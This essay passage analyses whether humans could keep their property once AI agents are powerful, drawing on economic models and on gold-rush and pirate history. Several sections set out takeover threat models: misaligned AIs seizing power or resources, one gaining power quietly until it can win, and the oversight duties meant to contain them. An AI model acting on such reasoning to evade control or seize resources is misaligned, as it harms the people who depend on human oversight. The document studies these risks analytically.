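They expect humans to stay better than AIs at some tasks for longer than people assume, for example because good training data is scarce or robots' hands are clumsy. After that, they rely on comparative advantage. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant needs a full hour and charges $300. The lawyer still hires the accountant, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

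Unlike the lawyer, an AI that can copy itself doesn't run short of time, so the argument depends on which other resource is scarce. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If chips are scarce, it might hire people to maintain its servers, because people don't run on chips, and it could pay them with goods it can make easily. If energy is scarce, people use up energy the AI needs, and it would do better to seize the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark".

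Even if chips are scarce, trade protects people only while an AI gains more from it than from taking the resources they live on, as *The Problem* argued with the example of horses. Suppose a technician's work saves an AI 10 chip-hours a day and her wages use 4, so it gains 6 a day by employing her. If it could turn her land and electricity into 8 chip-hours a day, it would gain more by taking them and maintaining the servers itself.

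A landowner who lives on rent is in a weaker position than the technician, because the owner can sell the land to an AI once, and after that the AI has no future trade with the owner to lose.

### Growing capability and the timing of rights

AIs that were moderately powerful when they received rights would probably get stronger. Salib and Goldstein argue that peace could still last a long time because war wastes resources, so both sides can do better by settling, as in Skaperdas's model. In their example, a war destroys 20% of all resources, so if each side is equally likely to win, each expects to get 40% of the original total by fighting.

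If the AI's chance of winning rises to 90%, it expects 72% from war and humans expect 8%. War still wastes 20%, so both sides could still do better by agreeing on a peaceful division, but humans may now have to accept little more than 8%. The argument therefore gives more reason to think that AIs would avoid war than that humans would keep their property.

The most serious objection to early rights is that they could speed up the loss of human control. If people grant rights before they know how to align AIs, a misaligned AI can earn money and spend it on chips, weapons and political influence. It may eventually become so strong that it doesn't fear war or need trade. Salib and Goldstein reply that, in their model, a moderately powerful AI without rights attacks anyway, so rights at worst postpone the war. They concede that the delay could hurt humans, who might have won the earlier war but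 would have no hope of winning the later one.

Their reply depends heavily on how likely war would be without rights. Suppose humans have an even chance of winning an early war and are certain to lose a late one. If an early war is certain without rights, granting them lowers the risk of defeat as long as the chance of a late war is below 50%. But if the chance of an early war is only 20%, the risk of defeat without rights is 10%, so granting them lowers the risk only if the chance of a late war is below 10%. The prisoner's dilemma makes early war look certain, and Salib and Goldstein chose that game partly because it is the hardest case.

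To slow the growth of AI power, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to AIs' rights. An AI could not improve itself without human oversight or invest in weapons or political influence, and it might have to log how it uses computing power. It would also have no right to privacy, self-improvement or unlimited copying. Courts would set penalties by how far a violation helped an AI escape control, since the violation might not yet have harmed anyone. A court could penalize an AI by taking its property, but these duties would work only while human institutions could detect violations and enforce penalties.

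They also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs seized power. Like Omohundro's scrambled energy store, it would make conquest less rewarding. AIs would lose a great deal without the most advanced chips, while humans could manage fairly well.

Salib and Goldstein would rather grant AIs rights too early than too late. Their deadline is the arrival of the first moderately powerful AI, but they suggest granting the rights as soon as AIs can use them to their own benefit. In most American states, minors can cancel their contracts because they may agree to foolish bargains, and the same concern applies to today's AIs.

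The best argument they can think of against early rights is that humans might find it very hard to revoke those rights once AIs were part of everyday economic life. They answer that humans would only need to do so after AIs had done something frightening, such as a failed takeover, and would then unite against the AIs. This is too optimistic. An AI planning a takeover has a strong reason to avoid frightening anyone until it can win, and one that gains power gradually through lawful business may never do anything alarming.

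### Punishing an AI or fleeing from it

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) considers AIs far too strong for humans to fight. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, imagines an AI that wants to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which humans own. He weakens the humans' position in four steps and works out in each case whether the AI would take everything.

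At the start, humans can still punish the AI. The AI chooses whether to buy the zinc or steal it, and if it steals, humans choose whether to punish it. The AI does best if it steals and goes unpunished, and worst if it steals and is punished. Humans will punish a theft only if they lose less by punishing it than by accepting it. If they would lose 4 by accepting the theft and 3 by punishing it, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc. If they would lose 5 by punishing it, the AI steals. Even a government that could defeat the AI might therefore leave small holdings unprotected, because it would lose more by defending them than by letting them be stolen.

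In the next step, no government can punish the AI, but several equally strong AIs each control a territory. The local AI can take everything or skim, leaving people enough to make them stay. If it takes everything, people move to a rival's territory with part of their capacity to produce zinc, so the local AI has less to take in future. Thompson calls the resulting competition a "market for theft", in which AIs attract people by robbing them less.

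He assumes that the rival takes less than the local AI would, perhaps because it needs less zinc, and that no AI can steal in another's territory. The AIs therefore already have something like a property rule, whose existence the model doesn't explain, and humans are among the things it divides up. The AIs respect each other's holdings but treat humans as outsiders, who can still choose which AI steals from them.

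Fleeing helps people who can take their wealth with them. The laboratory in the data centre could take its researchers and data to another building, but a landowner would have to leave the land behind.

### When a monopolist would tax instead of steal

Thompson applies an argument by the economist Mancur Olson to the case where humans cannot leave, because one AI dominates or all the AIs collude. Olson argued in 1993 that a secure ruler has an encompassing interest in what his subjects produce. A ruler who can take part of every future harvest loses by leaving the farmers too poor or discouraged to plant.

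In the model, the AI gets S if it takes everything today. Humans then have little reason to produce, so it gets only s in each later period. If it taxes instead, it gets a moderate amount T in every period, because humans keep enough to make further work worthwhile. Thompson assumes that S is greater than T and T is greater than s. If d is the AI's discount factor, taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − d), while taking everything is worth S now plus ds/(1 − d) later. Taxing is at least as good when

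T/(1 − d) ≥ S + ds/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives T ≥ S − dS + ds, which rearranges to

d(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right side is what the AI gains today by taking everything. The left side is how much less it gets in the next period than it took today, discounted to the present.

With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the condition is 8d ≥ 4, so the AI taxes if d is at least 0.5. When d = 0.9, taxing is worth 60 and taking everything is worth 28. When d = 0.3, taxing is worth about 8.6 and taking everything about 10.9.

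Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But it could be impatient, because its owner or a rival may replace it and it may have profitable uses for what it seizes. If it can triple its resources in one period by investing them, a unit today is worth three in the next period, a discount factor of one third. With that discount factor, the AI in the example would take everything, however long it expected to exist.

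A larger difficulty is Thompson's assumption about s, that humans go on producing zinc, only less of it, after the AI has robbed them. Suppose instead that the AI takes the mines and runs them with its own robots, earning 7 in each later period after all costs. The condition becomes 3d ≥ 4, which is impossible because d is below 1. Taking the mines gives the AI more than taxing does, both today (10 against 6) and in every later period (7 against 6), so the AI's patience no longer protects the humans. At a discount factor of 0.9, taking the mines beats taxing by 73 to 60, and at 0.99 by 703 to 600.

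The table shows how the required discount factor changes with s when S is 10 and T is 6.

| What the AI earns per period after taking everything (s) | Discount factor needed for taxation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 6 or more | None below 1 is enough |

Thompson assumes that T is greater than s, which rules out the last row. He defends the value of human output by comparative advantage, arguing that an AI might gain more by using its processing power on harder problems, such as interstellar engineering, and leaving zinc to humans. That may be true for some time, but his conclusion that total predation requires an impatient AI depends on human output being worth keeping.

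The same assumption determines who gets protection. A ruler of the kind Olson described has reason to leave a farmer enough to plant next year, but a landlord who only collects rent adds nothing to the harvest. If a piece of land yields 10 a period whoever owns it, then S and s are both 10, and any tax that leaves the owner something brings the AI less than taking the land. An AI with an encompassing interest therefore has reason to protect people who work, but not rentiers.

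Even for workers, the protection could be grim, since Thompson accepts that his argument also covers slavery. An AI that owned people would give them food, healthcare and education only insofar as this raised their output, and would avoid pointless cruelty. At best, it might commit to a fixed tax schedule or a fair procedure for taking property, as some human rulers have done to encourage investment. Humans would then have something close to property rights, but only for as long as the AI wanted their investment.

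### Refusing to produce before payment

In the hardest of Thompson's four cases, the AI has one chance to take from humans and no stake in their future. He adapts a model of trade with bandits in late precolonial west central Africa.

Humans move first. If they produce a large surplus, the AI steals it. If they produce only what they need to live, they have too little to be worth stealing. The AI can then use its time elsewhere or pay in advance for zinc that doesn't exist yet. Suppose the zinc is worth 5 to the AI after it has paid, and its best alternative use of the time is worth 3. If β is its discount factor for the wait between payment and delivery, it pays in advance when 5β is at least 3, which means β is at least 0.6. In general, β must be at least I/E, where I is the value of ignoring humans and E is the value of trading.

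Humans keep their side of the bargain because the AI would otherwise seize what little they have. Thompson says this bargain leaves them worse off than they would be under a taxing ruler with an encompassing interest. His payoffs don't clearly show this, because humans who sell on credit receive payment, while humans under that ruler receive nothing.

The model is ingenious, but it requires humans to act together. If some of them produce a surplus anyway, the AI can steal it and need not pay the rest. The AI could also force people to work by threatening them, which the model leaves out. And humans can withhold only what they have not yet produced, such as next year's zinc, while an AI can take existing land, machines and power stations today. People who live on rent therefore could not deter it by going on strike.

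Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans and has no interest in their resources. Such an AI would have no reason to steal from humans, but it might still harm them, for example by polluting. He suggests that humans could pay it to stop, though it is unclear what they could pay with if it wants nothing they have.

### An AI that fears its own helpers

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2017), an economist at the University of Toronto, finds a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on human strength or human work. The paper also starts with an AI that cares only about paperclips. To seize the world's resources, this AI would first need to allow the development of a capability for gaining power. Under certain designs for self-improving AI, it might lose control of that capability, just as humans might lose control of AI, and the capability could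 then take the resources the AI wanted for paperclips. The AI may therefore decide not to allow the development. Gans also sets out conditions under which it would go ahead and the catastrophe would follow.

According to Thompson, the danger comes from other AIs to which the paperclip AI would delegate acquiring resources. He sets this restraint aside in his own models by assuming an AI strong enough to control any such sub-agents. Salib and Goldstein also mention Salib's earlier argument that AIs with their own goals would have reasons not to improve themselves rapidly.

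A large enough potential gain could outweigh this caution. In a hypothetical example, a paperclip AI controls 10 units of resources and could build a sub-agent that would raise the total to 100 but might keep everything for itself. If the AI values only paperclips and each unit yields the same number of them, it should build the sub-agent unless the chance of betrayal is at least 90%. An AI that gained less from each additional unit would be more careful.

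The restraint also depends on AIs remaining bad at controlling other AIs. If an AI could inspect its sub-agents' weights, or use exact copies of itself with the same goal, they would be less of a threat to it. Such progress would help agents keep agreements with each other, as work on program equilibrium suggests, but it could also remove the protection Gans describes.

His argument also wouldn't help the laboratory in the data centre. An agent that can already break into the laboratory's machines doesn't need a new and more dangerous helper to do so. At most, the fear of losing control would discourage an AI from building up the power to take everything, which would benefit humans only incidentally.

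### What each argument requires of humans

The models differ most in what humans must be able to offer or threaten. These differences are large for humans who no longer work but still own property.

| Model | What humans need | Position of an owner who doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Salib and Goldstein, trade | Labour that AIs want to buy | Can sell resources once, then has nothing more to offer |
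| Thompson, punishment | A government that can afford to punish theft | Safe if the theft is large enough to be worth punishing |
| Thompson, flight | Wealth or skills that can move to a rival AI's territory | Keeps little if the property is land |
| Thompson, taxation | Output worth more to the AI than running things without them | No protection |
| Thompson, credit | Future output that they can refuse to produce | Existing property is exposed |
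| Gans, control of sub-agents | Nothing | Safe only from thefts that require dangerous new capabilities |

Only punishment directly protects people who own property but do not work, and it fails once AIs become stronger than any human government. Trade and taxation could continue after that, because even a very strong AI may prefer to leave some jobs to people, but they do little for owners who contribute no labour. If human labour then loses its value, these owners would have to rely on the difficulties AIs have with one another, as in Assadi's argument, or with their own creations, as in Gans's.

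## What human property would be worth if the titles were kept

Suppose agents respect every human title to houses, shares and power stations, perhaps because they fear setting a precedent. Humans no longer earn much by working, so most live on income from their property or on what others give them. How well they live depends on what their property can buy and on who writes the laws that apply to it.

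### Pensioners and aristocrats

Optimists compare the agents to workers who pay for other people's pensions. By one rough estimate, an American who earns more than $100,000 a year pays about a fifth of it in taxes to support older people. Few would choose to give that much to a 70-year-old stranger, who may be a millionaire. Workers pay because the alternatives, such as becoming an outlaw or leaving a country where their business is doing well, are worse. Agents might accept taxes that support humans for the same reason if the rate stays moderate, but they might well leave if it reached 99%.

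If the first capable agents could lease chips and factories from humans, they would have another reason to join human institutions, but only until they had chips and factories of their own. Comparing humans to pensioners assumes a government that answers to humans and can collect money from agents, because pensioners vote on the taxes that support them.

Humans might end up like Europe's landowning aristocrats, who dominated their societies until the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats lost most of their power within a century or two, but many became richer, some by investing in industry. Humans might likewise own a falling share of the world and live better every decade. Millidge, in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, uses the same history to argue that humans would lose control, but he largely agrees that they could live better. He thinks it is probably better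 to be a minor rich person with a country house today than a powerful lord several hundred years ago.

Readers of Millidge's essay disagree about how well the aristocrats did. Some say that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others cite the French royal family, the Ottoman caliphate and the Qing dynasty as counterexamples. The surviving nobility is a biased sample, because families that lost everything in a revolution or land reform have mostly dropped out of it. One reader asks the right question, which is what happened to the typical aristocrat, but the replies only estimate how many nobles there were.

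The comparison may overstate how fast humans would lose their share. Industrialists and workers grew richer by earning money, which may be harder for agents. If owners can copy an agent cheaply, competition among the copies will push its pay down toward the cost of running it, leaving it little to save. But humans may also have fewer ways to adapt than aristocrats, who could learn to run factories, because agents may be better at anything a human could learn.

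### Wages and capital income after full automation

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Restrepo models an economy in which computing power grows without limit and computers, given enough of it, can do every kind of work. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Energy production is probably bottleneck work, and live performance is probably supplementary. In the model, computers eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work, although people may keep working alongside them.

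From then on, a worker earns the value of the computing power it would take to replace her. Suppose that replacing any worker takes 10 chips and that each chip produces 3 units of output a day. Each worker then earns 30 units a day, however many chips there are. In an economy with 100 workers, labour receives half of all income if there are 1,000 chips, but only 1% if there are 99,000. People whose supplementary work nobody automates earn less than the cost of replacing them, since otherwise it would be profitable to automate their work too.

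Labour's share of income therefore falls toward zero, but Restrepo proves that total wages never drop below their level before automation. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI, they could produce what they used to produce. If they had been earning less than that in the wider economy, their move would raise total output. But the model assumes that the economy already uses everyone efficiently, so no such move can raise output, and wages must be at least as high as before automation.

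The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land and energy, its members have to outbid the AI economy for them and may fail. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of both. He adds that the combined income from wages and land would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". Humans do own them today, but if agents bought most of the land, they would receive much of this combined income, and human wages alone could fall below the cost of living.

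When wages are a tiny share of income, ownership of capital determines who is rich. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) revisit the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality keeps growing unless redistribution or a shock such as a war interrupts it. They think he was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers to use it. A third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands, so accumulating capital lowered the return on it and raised wages. Once robots can use the hammers, they argue, capital stays useful however much of it there is, and this check on inequality disappears.

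The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and apparently well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. As more income comes from capital, income inequality would rise toward the figures for wealth and shares. Poorer households would do particularly badly because much of their wealth is in their homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to an automated economy.

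*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses an argument that automation would freeze existing inequality. If everyone had equally good AI investment advisers, everyone would earn the same return, and all fortunes would grow at the same rate. Trammell and Patel expect the gaps to widen, because rich people tend to save more and have access to private investments closed to others. In their view, almost everything will eventually belong to those who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk, and can commit themselves and their heirs to keep doing so.

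In both models, AIs are capital that humans own, so humans together always own everything. If agents can own capital too, the conditions that Trammell and Patel list mostly favour the agents, and humans have the advantage only in starting wealth. An agent may have little to spend money on except its own growth, and they note that AIs may be able to commit to a policy much more easily than people can.

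### A smaller share of a richer world

Spending alone could reduce the human share of capital. In an example with invented numbers, humans and agents each own half of all capital, which returns 20% a year. Agents reinvest the whole return, while humans spend 5 percentage points of it and reinvest the other 15.

After 50 years, human wealth has grown by a factor of about 1,080 (1.15⁵⁰) and agents' wealth by a factor of about 9,100 (1.2⁵⁰). Although no one has taken any property from humans, their share of the total has fallen from 50% to about 11%.

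Whether humans are better off depends on what they want to buy. If the price of factory goods stays the same, they can buy about 1,080 times as many as at the start. But if the supply of land and energy can't grow, and their prices rise in proportion to total wealth, which is about 5,090 times larger, humans could buy about 79% less land and energy than at the start.

| Human spending each year, as a share of wealth | Growth in human wealth after 50 years | Human share of all wealth | Change in the land and energy it could buy |
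|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,990 times | 40% | 21% less |
| 5% | 1,080 times | 11% | 79% less |
| 10% | 117 times | 1.3% | 97% less |

Better technology could make up for some of this. If people learned to live equally well on a fifth of the land and energy, the loss in the middle row would hardly matter. Natural resources also account for only about 5% of income worldwide, and Trammell and Patel see few signs of an increase. But they expect the share to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. If that share rose from 5% to 50% and land prices rose with it, the fortune in the middle row would buy only about 2% as much land as it did at the start.

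The example also gives humans the same return as agents. If agents had access to better investments and humans earned only 18%, the human share after 50 years would be about 5%.

### Losing property by lawful means

A family that already owns its home and a field wouldn't have to buy land at the new prices, but it would still have to pay any tax on that property. One critic of the hopeful view asks how he could afford the land tax on a flat with room for several hundred server racks. A defender replies that shares and gold would rise in value too, perhaps faster than the tax.

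Suppose a household owns a plot worth 10 and shares worth 90, and each year spends 5% of the value of its shares and pays a 1% tax on the plot. Under the illustration's assumptions, the tax at first takes about 2% of what the household spends. It takes about 10% after 50 years and nearly 80% after 100 years, because the value of the plot keeps pace with total wealth and the value of the shares doesn't. This happens without any change in the tax rate, and nobody has to intend any harm. Trammell and Patel see good reasons to tax land more heavily than other capital, since a tax can't shrink the supply of land or drive it abroad.

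England's enclosures show how a legal reform can ruin people while the economy grows. Between about 1760 and 1830, Parliament passed many acts turning land that villagers had used in common into private farms. Enclosure probably helped raise farm output, and later generations of every class lived better. But many people who had lived off the commons became landless labourers, and most remained so for the rest of their lives. A similar reform in an AI economy might benefit a trillion agents and only a few humans, yet still count as a success if judged by total gains.

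Agents could also gain human property through lobbying, advertising and the small print in contracts. A reader of Millidge's essay argues that people are easy to talk into bad deals and that owning capital doesn't change this. If humans in the illustration lost an extra 1% of their wealth to agents each year through fees and bad deals, their share after 50 years would be about 6% instead of 11%. Loyal AI advisers could help prevent this, but agents could afford better ones.

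Millidge argues that humans would lose their share even without such tricks, because growth creates new kinds of capital. In the Industrial Revolution, factories and railways earned far more than the land that aristocrats owned. Humans could try to buy a part of everything, but stock indexes mostly cover large, established firms. Much of the growth happens in new firms, which often need little outside money. Investors who don't understand a new business also can't charge its founders the full value of the funding. An agent that founds a firm would therefore keep some of the profit and could reinvest it.

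Millidge then shows how losses compound. If existing owners start with the whole economy and lose 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, they still have about half of the economy after 69 rounds. If they lose half their share in each round, which he considers closer to today's economy, they have about 3% after five. He expects faster growth to shorten the rounds but doesn't say how long they would last, so these figures can't be converted into years. The calculation also leaves out any gains that humans might recover by taxing the newcomers or owning part of their firms.

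Owners can lose control of a firm before they lose their shares in it. A shareholder with small stakes in hundreds of companies knows little about any of them, and far less than their managers do. Millidge thinks owners today can do little more than prevent the worst abuses, and that they could do even less against AI agents that think faster and understand the business better.

One of his readers reasonably objects that if humans can build AIs that are both loyal and as capable as any others, they will have managers and workers devoted to their interests. In the aristocratic comparison, a class with 90% of the capital would also have 90% of the industrialists on its side. Humans might then keep most of their capital, but this would depend on the AIs' loyalty as much as on their property titles.

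### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Humans could prevent many of these losses through legislation if the government still served them. Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that it might gradually stop doing so. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarises the process they describe. AI first replaces human workers and decision-makers in the economy, and AI-generated content changes the culture. The state becomes effective but has no democratic participation, and institutions slowly stop serving human interests without a sudden takeover.

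Governments now depend on citizens who work, pay taxes and serve in the army. If most revenue came from AI companies and machines did the policing, rulers would lose much less by neglecting the public. A human with a valid title to a house would still be subject to whatever laws such a state passed.

Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. In an analysis of Kuwait, the Carnegie Endowment (2008) observed that states don't have to allow political freedom if they don't depend on taxing their citizens. But it also noted that oil money helps keep the Gulf monarchies stable and makes repression less necessary, so democratic practices can develop. Even this mixed precedent may be too encouraging, because an oil state still needs some of its citizens as soldiers and officials.

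Trammell and Patel think democracy could outlast human labour, because power can come from the ability to destroy as well as to produce. It would be a crime today for a worker to blackmail the rich by threatening to release a virus, but they see its illegality as a political fact that people could change. They imagine a system in which everyone has enough destructive power to demand a say, but not enough to destroy the world. This is the weakest part of their essay, because they don't explain how to keep such power within those limits. Agents might also be much better than humans at defending themselves.

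They are more convincing when they argue that a surviving democracy would find some kinds of redistribution easier, because it would no longer need to let people keep high incomes as a reward for hard work. But capital can leave. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax, so all new investment goes to the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital after around a decade if the return is 5%, and within a year if it is 100%. At the 20% return in the illustration, it would take a little over two years. A country that wanted to tax agents heavily would need other countries to do the same.

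Jedlička criticises accounts such as the one by Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In these accounts, society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas Jedlička argues that history suggests people organise and fight back. He also expects the prospect of very powerful AI to cause upheaval before the technology arrives. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats the decline as automatic, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win. Strikes and tax boycotts would lose their force as the economy depended less on people, so opposition would probably achieve most if it came early.

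### What ownership can secure without political power

Even perfectly secure titles would not help people who own nothing. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to Trammell and Patel, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. Once wages no longer covered their living costs, these people would depend on gifts or on a state that taxed others to support them.

Secure titles would probably give people who do own capital far more of anything that machines can make more of. These owners could also keep land they already had, as long as they could pay the taxes on it. But their titles wouldn't give them control over how agents ran their companies or over future tax laws.

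Supporting everyone with factory goods would cost agents very little. In the illustration, after 50 years, a 1% tax on agents' income would bring in about 360 times what all humans spent in the first year. But at the new prices, that revenue would buy only about 7% as much land as the first year's spending could have.

A claim to a fixed share of land rent would work better. If humans together received a tenth of all rent, they could always rent a tenth of the land, however rich the agents became. As long as natural resources account for 5% of income, this would cost 0.5% of total income. Trammell and Patel point out that a tax on natural resources can't stop inequality from growing, because it can't raise more than the resources earn. But it could still guarantee people somewhere to live and grow food.

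Humans who own a tenth of the land already have such a claim, but those who own none would need a law to create one. The agents might accept that law if they cared even slightly about humans, because they would give up so little. If they didn't care, humans would need enough political power to pass the law and stop the agents from repealing it.

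## Historical orders without a state, and the people they left out

English villagers lost their commons through acts of Parliament backed by courts and soldiers. Elsewhere, people have made and kept property rules where no government could enforce any, and some of those rules protected only the people who made them. The best-documented case is the California gold rush, where within about two years miners went from having no property rules to voting on written codes.

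### Mining claims in California

James Marshall found gold at a sawmill in January 1848, as the United States was taking California from Mexico. Less than three weeks later, the American commander, Colonel Richard Mason, abolished the Mexican mining laws and put nothing in their place. He had apparently not heard of the find. Congress passed no mining law until 1866. *Gold Rush Legacy* (Clay and Wright, 2012) cites conservative estimates that more than 175,000 people had reached California by the end of 1850.

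At first, finding gold gave a miner no right to it. *Gold Rushes Are All the Same* (McDowell 2012) describes a man who struck gold in 1848 while digging a hole for a tent pole and at once had some forty picks digging around him. When a Mexican miner made a rich find, four American volunteers dug in on each side of him until they had dug him out.

By 1849 most miners accepted that tools left in a hole meant its owner was coming back. Miners in each district then began meeting to write the rules down. The earliest codes set claim sizes between 10 by 10 and 15 by 15 feet. Clay and Wright tallied the subjects covered in 52 codes from 1850 to 1852.

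| Subject | Codes that covered it, out of 52 |
|---|---|
| Size of a claim | 52 |
| How many claims one miner could hold | 47 |
| Duty to work the claim | 42 |
| Sale or transfer | 36 |
| How to settle disputes | 24 |
| Restrictions on foreign miners | 8 |
| What counted as abandoning a claim | 4 |
| How to change the rules | 1 |

The gaps in the codes suggest that miners relied on custom for much of this. For example, almost every code required work, but hardly any defined abandonment. According to ESCLH's *We the Miners* (2022), a notice of McDowell's later book, miners tried and executed criminals on their own authority and refused to give up this power as the new state took shape. They usually picked a jury from the men in camp.

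McDowell reports that Americans hardly ever fought each other over claims, although they used force to expel other groups. The economist John Umbeck, who collected about two hundred codes, thought the rules gave each miner what he would have won by fighting. In his account, fighting for more land took time away from mining, so a miner would stop enlarging his claim when the extra land was no longer worth the time. By agreeing on claims of that size in advance, the miners could avoid the fight. McDowell objects that a gunfight can kill a man, not just take up his time, and that two thirds of Umbeck's codes date from after the rush. The lack of fighting is a weaker objection, since Umbeck's miners made their agreement to avoid fighting.

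The Brazilian gold rush of the 1980s, where the anthropologist David Cleary spent two years, provides better evidence of how miners punished rule-breakers. Cleary thought that a man who seized someone's claim would face the police and the victim's friends, and that labourers wouldn't work for him, stores wouldn't give him credit and neighbours wouldn't lend him fuel. This is community enforcement much as the theory describes it, though McDowell notes that nobody can verify Cleary's explanation.

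### A rule against idle owners

If a Californian miner stopped working his claim for a few days, often three or five depending on the local code, anyone could take it over, or "jump" it. Some codes made exceptions for illness or a lack of water, but the only way to profit from a claim without working it was to sell it. Clay and Wright (2004), in *Order Without Law?*, find that the codes dealt as much with the rights of claim-jumpers as with those of claim holders, and that this led to chronic insecurity and constant lawsuits.

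Clay and Wright attribute the rule to who took part in the meetings. Men without claims could usually attend and vote, and they were unlikely to let the first arrivals keep a whole district indefinitely. McDowell adds that most claims turned out to be poor, so even men who held claims expected to need new ones soon and could imagine themselves jumping a claim as easily as holding one.

This matters for humans who would live on income from property. Assadi expects agents to protect idle owners because the agents expect to be idle themselves one day. The miners expected to keep searching, so they made a rule that favoured whoever was ready to work. Agents that keep competing for new sites for power stations or data centres might well prefer the miners' rule. Humans who held such sites without using them would then lose them, even if the agents counted humans as full members.

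Voters could also change a rule quickly. In December 1850 the miners of Gold Mountain, in Nevada County, let claim holders leave their claims unworked until April. The next year they required every holder to record his claim by October or forfeit it.

Miners elsewhere have reached similar rules without knowing anything about California. McDowell describes small claims that depend on use in Brazil and Benin, and attributes the resemblance more to geology than to culture, since gold near the surface draws crowds who can dig it with cheap tools. These crowds kept fairly good order among themselves but often ignored legal titles. In Indonesia, thousands of independent miners overran land that mining companies owned, and one company, Aurora Gold, gave up in 2001 with a loss of $42 million. In Brazil, a landowner can usually collect about 5% of what miners find on his land, but if he reserves part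 of the land without working it, they may move in.

### Foreign miners and Native Californians

Few of the early codes restricted foreigners. Most of the exclusion came from armed groups of American miners and, from April 1850, from the new state legislature, which taxed foreign miners $20 a month. According to the American Social History Project's *Latin American and French Miners Protest the Foreign Miner’s Tax*, collectors took the tax only from non-white miners and left the English, Irish, Germans and Scandinavians alone. Miners around Sonora protested, and after a mob of Americans marched into the town, the protesters offered to pay $4 or $5 instead. San José State University's *Mexicans and the Gold Rush, 1848-1855* adds that Mexican miners had to pay the tax even if they were American citizens.

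Thousands of Mexicans and Chileans left. In March 1851 a San Francisco newspaper, the *Daily Alta California*, complained that their departure had ruined trade in the southern mines, because foreigners spent their gold locally while Americans took theirs home. Its editorial, reprinted in Hanover College's *Documents on the Foreign Miners Tax*, also describes impostors who posed as tax collectors to rob Mexicans. Merchants and editors campaigned against the tax, and the legislature repealed it that year. Driving out the foreigners therefore cost other Californians money, as Assadi's argument would predict. But the merchants were mainly defending their customers, and they would have had less reason to defend idle owners who had no income and could not keep buying from them.

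The legislature brought back the tax at a lower rate in 1852, and collectors turned to the Chinese. They paid 90% of it, according to PBS SoCal's *Before It Embraced Immigrants, California Championed the Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882*, and it supplied nearly a quarter of state revenue up to 1870. The economist Kanazawa (2005), in *Immigration, Exclusion, and Taxation*, finds that this revenue protected them for a while. Attempts to exclude Chinese workers failed in the early 1850s, when the state and local governments badly needed the money, and succeeded only after their finances improved later in the decade. A ruler that taxes outsiders instead of robbing them, as in Olson's theory, has less reason to tolerate them once it no longer depends on the tax.

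Even then the protection was weak. Charles De Long, a deputy sheriff who collected the tax, wrote in his 1855 diary that he hunted Chinese miners at night and sold about 80 licences in a day. In another entry he wrote that he had shot one of them and then returned home. Many camps barred Chinese miners, though FEE, a libertarian organisation, points out that the Chinese set up their own camps in many areas and secured property there.

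Native Californians lost far more. About half of the miners on the American River in 1848 were Indigenous, according to Bunk, a history website. The historian Benjamin Madley, who has made the fullest study of what followed, writes that the Indian population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to 30,000 in 1870, in an article excerpted by History News Network as *It's time to acknowledge the genocide of California's Indians*. By 1880 census takers found only 16,277, according to Truthout's *Does the Mass Murder of Indigenous Americans in California Qualify as Genocide?*

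By Madley's count, state militia expeditions killed at least 1,340 Native Californians and vigilantes killed at least 6,460. That is at least 7,800 deaths, a small part of the fall of about 120,000 in California's Native population. Disease, starvation and dislocation killed many of the rest, but people who still had their land and food would have been less likely to starve.

California's legislature made the killing easier. In 1850 it barred Indians from voting, serving on juries and giving evidence against white people in criminal cases, so survivors could not testify against white attackers. It also let white people take custody of Indian children and hire Indian prisoners. Later in the decade it raised up to $1.51 million for militia operations. On December 31, 1854, 116 militiamen attacked the Tolowa people and killed hundreds, suffering one casualty, according to the USC Shoah Foundation's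 *Benjamin Madley presents on the genocide of California Indians*.

A government paid for much of this violence, so the lack of a state can't explain all of it. The miners who had kept strict rules among themselves became voters, and the government they elected protected roughly the same people their rules had protected. Meanwhile, Americans went on mining under their local codes, and Congress confirmed much of the system in law between 1866 and 1872. Robbing outsiders may have made the American miners' own claims less secure, but not enough to stop the rush.

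### Pirate articles and merchants' letters

Pirate crews needed rules among themselves in order to rob other people. Leeson's *The Calculus of Piratical Consent* reprints part of the written articles of Bartholomew Roberts's crew, which sailed around 1720. The captain and the quartermaster each received two shares of any prize, and the gunner one and a half. A man who lost a limb received 800 dollars from the common fund. If a pirate robbed a shipmate, the crew would slit his nose and ears and put him ashore.

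A pirate captain with enough power to lead an attack could also cheat his crew. Leeson (2007), in *An-arrgh-chy*, describes how pirates limited this danger by dividing power. The crew could vote the captain out, and they elected a quartermaster who shared out food and plunder, settled disputes and applied the ship's articles. This was a fairly easy way to keep an enforcer from robbing the people he served, but it worked on ships where everyone was armed and slept within reach of everyone else.

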